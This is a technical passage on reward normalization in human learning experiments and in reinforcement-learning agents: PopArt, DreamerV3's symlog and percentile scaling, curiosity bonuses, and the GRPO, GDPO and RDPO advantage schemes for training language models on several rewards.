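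The repetition model can produce this result if the bias builds up slowly. Suppose the bias for each 70% symbol starts at zero, people choose the symbol on 80% of trials, and each trial moves the bias 2% of the way toward 1 if they chose it or toward 0 if they didn't. The average bias is then 0.51 after 50 trials and 0.36 after 30. If each trial moved the bias 20% of the way, both averages would be 0.80, so the extra trials would make no difference.

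However, people who chose between a pair 20 more times also saw 20 more outcomes for each symbol, so they may have been surer of what it paid. In the tasks where Wagner and colleagues asked for ratings of payoff probability, people agreed more closely about the symbols they had chosen more often. A cautious person might prefer a symbol just because they knew its payoff better. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing everyone the same outcomes and varying only which symbols they had to choose.

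The task was also a weak test of the goal account. The better symbol rarely lost on a trial when the worse one won, so the internal signal added little to the ordinary reward, and the goal model scored almost the same as the absolute model.

Two further tasks used one pair of symbols that were rewarded 76% and 56% of the time and another pair rewarded 60% and 40% of the time, so the difference within each pair was 20 percentage points. When early outcomes made the 76% symbol look worse than it was, people chose it less while learning, and half of the 30 people preferred it to the 60% symbol in the transfer test. Without the misleading early outcomes, 83% of 29 people preferred it. This fits a repetition bias, but the bad early outcomes could also have lowered the symbol's learned value.

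### Comparing the models

The repetition model fitted best in at least 12 of the 15 datasets. The table compares its scores with those of its main rivals on four tasks with three-symbol sets. Lower scores are better, and the measure penalizes models for flexibility. Scores can be compared only within a row.

| Dataset | Repetition | Internal goal | Nonlinear range |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task, all payoffs shown | 2,140 | 1,948 | 2,186 |
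| New task, only the chosen payoff shown | 4,176 | 4,275 | 4,199 |
| 2023 data, best symbol blocked on half of trials | 27,030 | 28,633 | 28,245 |
| 2023 data, best symbol blocked on three-quarters of trials | 28,263 | 30,354 | 30,049 |

The goal model was clearly the best explanation in the first task, where people could see whether they had obtained the best payoff. The repetition model does not depend on that information, so it had an advantage when people saw only the payoff from the option they chose. Wagner and colleagues also found that repetition mattered more in tasks with more sets to remember, and they suggest that repeating a choice takes less mental effort.

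The last two rows conflict with an earlier analysis. During peer review, Bavard and colleagues tested a habit model on their first 150 participants and found that it predicted choices better than absolute values but worse than the nonlinear range rule. They also argued that if repetition explained the experiments with blocked symbols, people should have preferred the middle symbol to the best one in the same set, but they did not. This argument is strong against repetition alone but weaker against a model that adds repetition to absolute value, because a large enough difference in payoff can outweigh the bias toward repeated choices.

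The two groups also evaluated their models differently. Bavard and colleagues fitted them to the learning phase and scored them on the transfer test, while Wagner and colleagues fitted and scored them on both phases together. A model with a repetition term can score better overall by predicting that people will repeat their choices during learning, even if repetition does not cause their later mistakes. The better overall fit is therefore only indirect evidence about the transfer test.

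The same caution applies to the link between what people chose while learning and what they preferred later. In the 2018 data, whenever people preferred a losing symbol to a winning one, they had chosen the losing symbol more often during learning. But the better symbol of a pair is chosen more often and also has a higher relative value, so every account predicts this. Comparisons between symbols with equal average payoffs are more informative, and across 25 of them the correlation between earlier choices and later preference was 0.62. The correlation was almost the same across 18 comparisons between symbols of equal relative value, where someone who learned only relative values should have had no preference.

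The repetition model does not easily explain some results. In the first 2023 experiment, which Wagner and colleagues did not reanalyse, people chose the best symbol slightly less reliably in three-symbol sets than in two-symbol sets, but in the transfer test they preferred the best symbols from the three-symbol sets. With blocked symbols, leaving out the repetition bias on trials where people had to settle for the middle symbol improved the model's fit further, even though those trials would have built up a habit of choosing that symbol.

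People's ratings are a more general problem for the repetition model, in which the learned values stay accurate and the repetition bias affects only choices. Among symbols of equal value, people gave higher ratings to those they had chosen more often, and the differences in choices and ratings had a correlation of 0.41. Bavard and colleagues had also asked for ratings, and found that always choosing the higher-rated symbol would have closely reproduced people's transfer choices. The ratings suggest that the bias either changes the values themselves or affects how people report them.

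The evidence is strongest against the divisive rule as an account of learning from experience, and against a range rule that ignores what people choose. Neither the goal account nor the repetition account explains all the other findings. People's preference for a middle symbol that was sometimes the best available supports both accounts, while their preference for a symbol from a more familiar pair supports repetition. Wagner and colleagues accept that people may also use internal goals or normalization, and a combination seems more likely than repetition alone.

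### What repetition would mean for reward design

If people rescale rewards before storing them, normalization directly causes their transfer errors. A designer who normalizes rewards separately in each training context might then expect an AI system to make similar errors. If the errors instead come from repetition, they are not evidence that normalized rewards are harmful. People's choices would also not show that the brain normalizes rewards to learn better, although recordings of neurons would still show range adaptation.

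To remove a bias that comes from repeated choices, a designer would need to control how often each context appears in training and how often the system takes each action, or train the system on choices between options from different contexts. Replacing normalized rewards with raw ones would not remove the bias. The scale of the rewards would still matter, because a difference in reward has to be large enough to outweigh the bias.

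Errors that come from repetition would also be easier to correct afterwards, because a learner with a strong habit and accurate values could use those values, which a learner that stores only relative values lacks. This would not help a system that learns action probabilities directly, without storing values.

Designers can test the two explanations directly in an artificial system. They can train two copies on the same sequence of actions and outcomes, one with raw rewards and the other with normalized rewards, and then have each choose between options from different contexts. If only the copy trained on normalized rewards prefers the worse option, the normalization is responsible. If both do, the designers should check how often each action appeared in training.

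## Atari agents: clipping rewards, and rescaling that can be undone

In 2015, researchers at DeepMind published the deep Q-network (DQN), a program that learned to play many different Atari video games with the same settings for every game. Scores vary widely between these games. Winning a point in Pong earns 1, while eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can earn 1,600. DQN therefore clipped its rewards, so that anything above 1 counted as 1 and anything below −1 counted as −1. This let the researchers use the same learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update changes the network) for all the games.

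### Why large rewards upset the learning rate

DQN estimates how much total reward will follow each possible action. After acting, it moves its estimate towards a target:

target = reward + 0.99 × estimated value of the best next action

The 0.99 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its size.

In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) show why no single learning rate suits raw scores. When the targets double, the errors double, and so do the weights the network's last layer needs. Updates to the earlier layers quadruple because they depend on the product of the two. If the targets in one game are 64 times those in another, those updates are about 4,096 times as large. The researchers measured typical update sizes on 57 games and found that, across 95% of the games, they ranged over more than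 six orders of magnitude with raw rewards and almost four with clipped ones.

But clipping changes what the agent learns to do. In Ms. Pac-Man, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost at least 100. After clipping, each gives a reward of 1, so two pellets are worth more than one 1,600-point ghost. The agent learns to collect rewards as often as possible, whatever their size.

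The researchers then trained Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, on the original rewards, using PopArt to keep the updates manageable. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained on clipped rewards had not favoured ghosts over pellets and scored 2,711. The new agent hunted ghosts and scored 4,964.

In Time Pilot, removing the clipping lowered the score. The PopArt agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and advances the game to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved. This safer strategy earned more in the long run, 8,339 points against the PopArt agent's 4,870. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly blame the agents' short horizon, since both considered only the next dozen seconds or so. With that horizon, an agent could score higher by maximizing clipped rewards than by maximizing the game's actual points.

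### How PopArt works

PopArt stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It normalizes the learning target, which is an estimate of total future reward, and leaves the rewards themselves alone. For each new target Y, it updates a running mean μ and a running average ν of the squared targets, then calculates the spread σ:

new μ = (1 − β) × old μ + β × Y

new ν = (1 − β) × old ν + β × Y²

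new σ = √(new ν − new μ²)

The constant β sets how quickly the statistics change. The network then learns to predict a running z-score:

normalized target = (Y − μ) ÷ σ

To get an estimate in points, PopArt reverses the calculation. If h is the input to the last layer, and w and b are that layer's weight and bias, the estimate is:

estimate = σ × (w × h + b) + μ

This creates a problem, because a change in μ or σ would shift the estimates for every situation in the game, including those that the new target has nothing to do with. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the last layer at the same moment:

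new w = w × old σ ÷ new σ

new b = (old σ × b + old μ − new μ) ÷ new σ

Suppose the mean μ is 5, the spread σ is 20 and the weight β on each new target is 0.2, and a target of 100 arrives. The new mean is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 100 = 24. The average squared target rises from 425 to 2,340, so the new spread is √(2,340 − 576) = 42. The normalized target is 1.81 with the new statistics, compared with 4.75 with the old ones.

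If w is 0.5 and b is 0, the adjustment changes them to 0.238 and −0.452. The table shows the estimates for two other situations in the game.

| Input to the last layer | Estimate before | New statistics, old layer | New statistics, adjusted layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 45 | 15 |
| 3 | 35 | 87 | 35 |

The adjustment keeps both estimates the same. Without it, one large target would triple the estimate for the first situation, although the agent has learned nothing new about that situation. After the adjustment, the network takes an ordinary learning step towards the normalized target of 1.81.

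Updating the statistics before learning also keeps every normalized target within √((1 − β) ÷ β) of zero. That limit is 2 in this example and about 100 at β = 0.0001, the setting the researchers used for Atari. It applies only to the normalized target, so the estimate in points can still be as large as necessary.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested how much the adjustment matters on a simpler problem. A network learned to convert binary numbers below 1,024 into ordinary ones, but every thousandth example was 65,535. Normalization without the adjustment sped up learning, but errors on the small numbers jumped after each large one. The adjustment prevented these jumps and allowed the normalization statistics to change about 3,000 times as fast.

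PopArt's last-layer adjustment plays the same role as the change in connections that Rustichini and colleagues proposed for monkeys choosing between juices, but PopArt is designed to compensate for rescaling exactly and immediately.

### Results with and without clipping

With PopArt, typical update sizes on 95% of the games spanned less than two orders of magnitude, a narrower range than with clipping. The PopArt agent did at least as well as the clipped one on 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference was close to zero. Results on individual games varied far more, as this selection shows.

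| Game | Human | Clipped | Unclipped with PopArt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.9 | 20.6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 2,413 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Time Pilot | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 17,668 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |

Pong is a useful check because its rewards never exceed 1 in size, so clipping leaves them unchanged. The two agents scored almost the same on it. In Star Gunner, the PopArt agent scored lower than the 664 points of an agent that pressed buttons at random.

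These comparisons change both the rewards and the normalization. The researchers did not test PopArt with clipped rewards, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether a drop in score like the one in Star Gunner came from the unclipped rewards or from PopArt. The ghost hunting is easier to attribute to the unclipped rewards, because an agent that earns 1 for everything has no reason to prefer ghosts.

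Van Hasselt and colleagues also saw a use for their method in problems with several signals. If a network normalizes each signal separately, a designer can weight the signals by importance instead of using the weights to compensate for their different units.

### DreamerV3's symmetric logarithm

PopArt's constants change throughout training. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presents DreamerV3, an agent that instead compresses large numbers with a fixed formula. Using the same settings throughout, DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control and Minecraft. It has three parts: a world model that predicts what will happen, a critic that estimates future reward, and an actor that chooses actions.

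The formula is a symmetric logarithm, or symlog, and symexp reverses it:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

symexp(x) = sign(x) × (e^|x| − 1)

An ordinary logarithm is undefined for zero and negative numbers, which symlog handles. It also barely changes numbers close to zero.

| Reward | Clipped | Symlog | Symlog, then symexp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 25 | 1 | 3.26 | 25 |
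| 1,600 | 1 | 7.38 | 1,600 |
| −1,600 | −1 | −7.38 | −1,600 |

In a 2023 preprint version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner and colleagues write that symlog avoids DQN's truncation of large targets, the shifts in targets caused by changing running statistics, and PopArt's adjustments to the network's weights.

Reversing the formula recovers a single number exactly, but not the average of several numbers. Suppose an action earns 1,600 half the time and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 800 on average. A network that learns the average symlog value will settle at 3.69. Symexp turns that into 39, so the agent would prefer an action that always earns 100.

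Dreamer predicts rewards and returns (a return is the total reward from some point onward) with a method that avoids this bias. The critic has a fixed list of possible values, spaced exponentially from about −485 million to 485 million, and learns a probability for each. Its estimate is the average of the values themselves, weighted by these probabilities. In the example, that gives half of 1,600, or 800. The size of each update depends only on the probabilities, so a large reward does not produce a large update.

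Dreamer's methods can also help simpler agents. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) added them to PPO, a widely used training algorithm. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that symlog was especially helpful on Atari when reward clipping was off.

### A floor for rare rewards

Dreamer's actor has a composite objective. It learns to increase the return, but it also gets a small bonus for keeping its choices unpredictable, so that it continues to explore. The weight on this bonus is 0.0003 in every task. For a fixed weight to work, returns need a similar scale everywhere, so Dreamer divides them:

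actor's signal = (return − critic's estimate) ÷ max(1, S)

S is the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the returns in a batch, smoothed over time. This is a form of range normalization. Using percentiles instead of the lowest and highest returns keeps a few exceptional episodes from shrinking the returns of all the others. Dreamer does not need to subtract the lowest value, because shifting every return by the same amount would not change what the actor learns.

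Because of the maximum in the formula, Dreamer never divides by less than 1, which matters when rewards are rare. If only one predicted future in a hundred contains a reward, the 5th and 95th percentiles are both close to zero, and S reflects little more than errors in the critic's estimates. The table uses made-up figures to compare dividing by S alone with dividing by max(1, S).

| Situation | Difference in return | S | Divided by S | Divided by max(1, S) |
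|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring game | 50 | 500 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Modest rewards | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No reward found yet, only noise | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Without the floor, meaningless differences would influence the actor more than real rewards do in the other two rows. They would also outweigh the bonus for unpredictability just when the agent most needs to explore. With the floor, the noise stays small. Hafner and colleagues report that dividing by a standard deviation fails for the same reason when rewards are rare, and they found no settings for it that worked reliably across their range of tasks. (Small spreads can cause similar trouble in training language models.)

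Because the floor is fixed at 1, the units of reward matter again, and a designer still has to decide how large a meaningful reward should be. In Minecraft, Dreamer earns 1 point for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond and loses 0.01 for each heart of health. If a designer divided all these rewards by 1,000, S would stay below 1 and Dreamer would not scale them back up. The bonus for unpredictability would then count for 1,000 times as much relative to the task.

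Hafner and colleagues removed the techniques one at a time on 14 tasks to see what each contributed. The return scaling and the critic's list of values both improved average performance, though some changes to the world model's training improved it more. Each technique was critical in some tasks and made no difference in others.

### Adding curiosity to a task reward

In some games, an agent that acts at random almost never earns a reward. Researchers often add a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, so the total is a composite reward. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), one network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The bonus is the prediction error, which is larger on screens unlike those the agent has seen before.

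A prediction error has no natural unit, and its size varies between games and during training. Burda and colleagues therefore divide the bonus by a running standard deviation of the total future bonus. They still clip the task reward to between −1 and 1, then add the two, giving the task reward twice the weight of the bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, their agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without the bonus and 4,753 for people.

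Keeping the rewards on a steady scale did not ensure the right balance between them. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must save two of its four keys for the last doors. Opening an easier door earns an immediate reward, and the curiosity bonus for saving the key was usually too small to outweigh that reward.

Dividing a curiosity bonus by its running standard deviation can also keep the bonus large for too long. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) calculates the standard deviation mainly from recent batches and sets no minimum beyond a tiny constant. If every prediction error fell to a hundredth of its size, the standard deviation would fall by the same factor, and the normalized bonus would return to its old level even though little remained to discover. One solution is to reduce the weight on the bonus during training, which the formula in *RLeXplore*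 (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) allows.

Yuan and colleagues tested eight curiosity methods with the bonus divided by a running standard deviation, scaled by range normalization (also called min-max scaling), or left unscaled. They used Super Mario Bros. without any task reward and a maze-like puzzle with a rare task reward. In both, agents using nearly all of the methods failed to explore unless the bonus was normalized. In Super Mario Bros., range normalization gave better and more consistent results for most methods than the usual division by a running standard deviation.

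We can learn little from that advantage about how to balance curiosity against a task, because the Super Mario Bros. agent's only reward was the bonus. The bonus's scale could affect only how well training worked, as with raw scores in Atari.

Researchers can also estimate the future task reward and the future bonus separately, and combine them only when updating the agent. Yuan and colleagues found that separate estimates worked better than a single estimate of the sum in mazes with rare rewards. Burda and colleagues had expected the same in Montezuma's Revenge, but a single estimate did slightly better when both rewards stopped at the end of each game. On eight difficult 3D tasks, Guo and colleagues also applied PopArt separately to each reward, and let the statistics for the curiosity reward change 1,000 times as fast as those for the task reward.

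### Methods in recent agents

Some later agents keep Dreamer's approach. Hafner and colleagues note that TD-MPC2, a 2024 agent for controlling simulated robots, also scales returns by percentiles. *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents* (2025) combines a curiosity bonus with predicting rewards and returns by classification, and reports that both improve performance. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on DreamerV3 and keeps its running return statistics. In two of its modes, the agent leaves returns it has given no weight out of these statistics, so they cannot affect the scale for the rest.

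### Recoverable and lossy rescaling

Rescaling can be undone if the system can recover the original value from a known formula and the constants it has kept. PopArt keeps its mean and spread, and symlog has a fixed inverse. Clipping loses information, because a clipped reward of 1 could have come from a pellet or a ghost, and the system cannot tell which from the clipping limits.

A learner can recover the original rewards from range values or z-scores only if it keeps the constants used to compute them. People who preferred 7.5 cents to 25 cents had partly lost the absolute values. A program could store the same relative values, 0.75 and 0.25, along with the scale of each pair, 10 cents and 1 euro. Multiplying each value by its scale would give 7.5 and 25 cents, and the program would correctly choose the 25 cents.

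Recoverable values help only if the system uses them when it chooses. Dreamer's critic estimates returns in their original units, but its actor chooses actions without using those estimates. Returns still keep their ranking, because Dreamer divides all the returns in a batch by the same number. If a designer gave each task its own divisor, a small return in one task could influence the actor as much as a large return in another. The critic's estimates would still be accurate, but the actor would not use them to correct its choices.

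## Language models trained on several rewards: normalizing before or after adding

Dreamer compares each return with its critic's estimate. Many training methods for language models have no critic, and instead compare several responses that the model wrote to the same prompt. One widely used method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the model writes a group of rollouts. A scoring program adds up the rewards of each rollout, and GRPO converts the totals into advantages:

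advantage = (total − mean of the group's totals) ÷ standard deviation of the group's totals

This is a z-score with the group as its comparison set. Four rollouts with totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0 get advantages of 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22, using the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of rollouts. Training then makes every token of the first rollout more probable and every token of the last one less probable.

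### Spreads as hidden weights

GRPO normalizes after adding, so it never puts the separate rewards on a common scale. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, work out what this does to their influence. Any reward can be split into its group mean and its distance from that mean:

reward = mean + standard deviation × standardized reward

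Subtracting the group's mean total removes the means. For two rewards, A and B, this leaves:

total − mean total = (spread of A × standardized A) + (spread of B × standardized B)

The final division scales both terms by the same factor, so each standardized reward is weighted by its own standard deviation. If the designer has also set weights, the weight for each reward multiplies that reward's standard deviation.

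Suppose a designer adds a correctness reward that runs from −3 to 3 to a format reward of 0 or 1, giving each a weight of 1. In a large group of rollouts, half score 3 for correctness and half score −3, so the standard deviation of the correctness reward is 3. If 99% of the rollouts have the right format, the standard deviation of the format reward is about 0.1. Adding the raw rewards is then equivalent to adding their standardized versions with weights of about 30 to 1.

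In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) had already proved a related result. When rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. With standard deviations of 3 and 0.1, the correlations are 0.999 and 0.03, so the advantage barely reflects the format reward.

Ichihara and colleagues also trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A small Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model avoided difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its outputs was a simplified English sentence that scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model, used as a judge, preferred the GRPO model's translations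 to the original model's only 36% of the time. When they normalized each reward separately, that figure rose to 69%.

Hidden weights are sometimes appropriate. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that the right method depends on what the designer's weights are meant to apply to. If a point of correctness and a point of format are worth the same, a reward that varies by six points should outweigh one that varies by a single point, and plain addition is correct. Plain addition goes wrong when the units are arbitrary, as they were for readability and accuracy.

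The spreads also change from prompt to prompt. Suppose all four rollouts for a hard problem are wrong and lose 0.010, 0.012, 0.014 and 0.016 points for length. Correctness has no spread, so it has no weight. GRPO divides the small differences in length penalty by an equally small standard deviation, which gives the shortest wrong answer an advantage of 1.16. A correct answer gets only 0.87 when two of four rollouts are correct and nothing else differs.

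### GDPO: normalizing each reward first

Adding first also loses information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two yes-or-no rewards and two rollouts. If the first rollout earns nothing and the second earns one reward, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second rollout earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, but the advantages are the same, because the standard deviation doubles along with the difference. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum.

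Liu and colleagues, a team at NVIDIA, proposed Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) in January 2026. It first computes a separate advantage for each reward:

advantage for one reward = (reward − group mean of that reward) ÷ group standard deviation of that reward

If a reward is the same for the whole group, its advantage is zero. GDPO then multiplies each advantage by the designer's weight and adds them up. Finally, it normalizes the sums across the whole batch, which contains the rollouts for many prompts:

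final advantage = (sum − batch mean) ÷ batch standard deviation

The last step keeps the advantages from growing as designers add rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to improve. The step applies the same adjustment to every rollout in the batch, so it preserves the relative sizes of the differences between groups. The table doesn't include this step.

| Rewards earned by the two rollouts | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
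|---|---|---|---|
| None; one | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| None; both | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| One; both | 1, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

GDPO makes a larger update when the better rollout wins on both rewards. It can also separate rollouts that have the same total, as in this group of four:

| Rollout | Correct | Right format | Total | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
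| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

The first rollout gets the most credit because correct answers were rarer than correct formats in this group. If two rollouts had been correct and only one had used the right format, GDPO would have favoured the one with the right format. Rarity can indicate difficulty, but it doesn't measure how much the designer cares about each reward.

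Normalizing each reward before adding still loses some information. Liu and colleagues give an example with three rollouts, where the first two earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's would be nonzero, but this is true only before the two rewards' advantages are added. The first reward contributes 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 and the second contributes −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15, so with equal weights they cancel.

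Four months before GDPO, Ichihara and colleagues published the same rule of normalizing rewards before adding them, without the batch step. In *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, Zhu, Su and Liu (2026) separately proposed the rule for models that classify images. They had noticed that the format reward levelled off early in training while other rewards were still changing.

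Normalizing each reward before adding removes the hidden weight on the standardized rewards but creates one on the raw points. Olaleye and colleagues show that a raw point then counts for the designer's weight divided by the reward's standard deviation. Suppose that 15 of 16 rollouts have the right format and eight are correct. The standard deviations are 0.25 for format and 0.52 for correctness, so if the designer weights both equally, a point for format counts about twice as much as a point for correctness. A reward that barely varies across a prompt's rollouts can therefore get a large weight on that prompt. Olaleye and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this may lead GDPO to learn from noise.

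### Tests on tool calling

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model has to choose a function, such as a weather lookup, and fill in its inputs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on about 4,000 examples with four rollouts per question. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. The table gives scores on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test, averaged over five training runs.

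| Training method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The third row shows a simpler remedy, in which GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the spread. Totals of 0 and 2 then give larger advantages than totals of 0 and 1, which solves the problem in the two-rollout example. But the model trained this way never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The hidden weights may also have contributed. When rollouts differ only in format, their totals differ by 1 point, while differences in correctness can reach 6 points. Dividing by the spread brings the advantages in both kinds of group to the same size, and without it the groups that differ in correctness dominate the batch.

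With a model twice as large, GDPO's lead was smaller, at 40.9% against 39.2% for accuracy and 82.2% against 81.6% for format.

Other researchers have since repeated the comparison, training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and using a newer version of the test (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026, *Make Sparse Rewards Count*). GDPO raised accuracy from 48.5% to 50.4%, and the share of responses in the correct format from 81.0% to 97.1%. Almost all of the improvement in format came from conversations with several turns, where that share rose from 43% to 91%. On single requests, both methods were above 99%.

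*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same tool-calling results for the smaller model, so it is not a second replication on that task, but its other tasks add evidence. When models wrote database queries, GDPO raised average accuracy from 65.4% to 67.3% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 70.9% to 71.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. When models followed instructions with many constraints, the gains were 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points, smaller than the variation between runs.

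Olaleye and colleagues found that neither GRPO nor GDPO was consistently better. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on tool calls with two, three or four rewards, and tested it on prompts it had not seen. With two rewards, GRPO averaged 0.479 on accuracy and GDPO 0.474. With three, GDPO scored higher, 0.446 to 0.397, though GRPO's results varied widely between runs. With four, GRPO scored very slightly higher in both of the runs they scored. They used only 32 rollouts per training step, far fewer than Liu and colleagues. Their secondary rewards were given only when the accuracy reward was above zero, so the rewards rose and fell together.

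Zheng and colleagues also identified an imbalance that GDPO leaves in place. It gives each reward the same spread within a group, but only in groups where that reward varies. If the model earns a yes-or-no reward with probability p, the share of groups of size G in which the reward varies is:

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With four rollouts, a reward that the model earns half the time varies in 88% of groups, and one that it earns 99% of the time varies in 4%. The first reward therefore contributes to about 22 times as many groups. Zheng and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the rarer signal by the square root of that ratio (4.7 here), up to a fixed limit. With this correction, the smaller model learned the format sooner, reaching a reward of 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. By the end of training, accuracy differed from GDPO's by less than one percentage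 point.

### Mathematics: shorter answers, mixed accuracy

Correctness and brevity compete more directly than correctness and format do. Liu and colleagues trained three models on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. One reward was 1 for a correct answer, and the other was 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Of their five tests, this was the one on which the original models most often exceeded the 4,000-token limit.

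| Model | Measure | Before this training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over 4,000 tokens | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over 4,000 tokens | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over 4,000 tokens | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for every model, but none of the trained models was as accurate as it had been before training. The original models are hard to match because they could write up to 32,000 tokens and usually used more than 4,000. A designer who needs short answers may accept the lower accuracy. AIME has only 30 problems, so even with 16 attempts at each, a difference of two or three points amounts to less than one problem.

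Across five tests and three models, GDPO and GRPO were each more accurate than the original model in 10 of 15 comparisons. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10, tied in one and less accurate in four. Its advantage was clearest for the smallest model, where it beat GRPO on all five tests. The length results were more consistent, as GDPO produced fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons.

The training curves for the smallest model suggest why changing the order of normalization and addition doesn't solve the main difficulty. With both methods, the model earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered more with GDPO, while with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. Liu and colleagues tried to prevent the initial drop by lowering the weight on length and by giving the length reward only for correct answers.

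They also trained the 7-billion-parameter model to write code. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct answers, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were about equal, but GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

### RDPO: compressing outliers and removing correlations

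GDPO's z-scores are sensitive to outliers. If only one rollout in a group of 16 succeeds, its z-score is 3.75 and each of the others gets −0.25, so that one rollout accounts for half of the group's total absolute advantage. GDPO also counts shared information twice when two rewards measure nearly the same thing. In May 2026, Bai and colleagues at the Chinese company Meituan proposed Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization (RDPO) to address both problems.

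For each reward, RDPO sorts the group's scores from lowest to highest and compresses the gaps between neighbours:

gap = log(1 + difference ÷ (β × typical spread))

The typical spread is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of that reward across the batch, and β sets the strength of the compression. Suppose the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 100, and β times the typical spread is 1. The gap between 3 and 100 makes up 98% of the distance from lowest to highest before compression and 77% afterwards. The outlier still stands out, but the first three scores are easier to tell apart.

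RDPO next places the rollouts at positions between 0 and 1, spaced in proportion to the compressed gaps. It then replaces each position with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution (the bell curve). A position of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. This puts yes-or-no rewards, fractions and open-ended scores on a similar scale.

The second stage removes correlations through an operation known as whitening. If **A** is the list of a rollout's advantages, one for each reward, and Σ is the table of covariances between them, the whitened list is:

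**W** = Σ^(−1/2) **A**

RDPO estimates Σ from a running average over training. It then adds up the entries of **W** and, like GDPO, normalizes the sums across the batch.

With only two rewards, whitening does less than its description suggests. If they have equal spreads and a correlation of ρ, the sum of the whitened advantages works out as:

(A₁ + A₂) ÷ √(1 + ρ)

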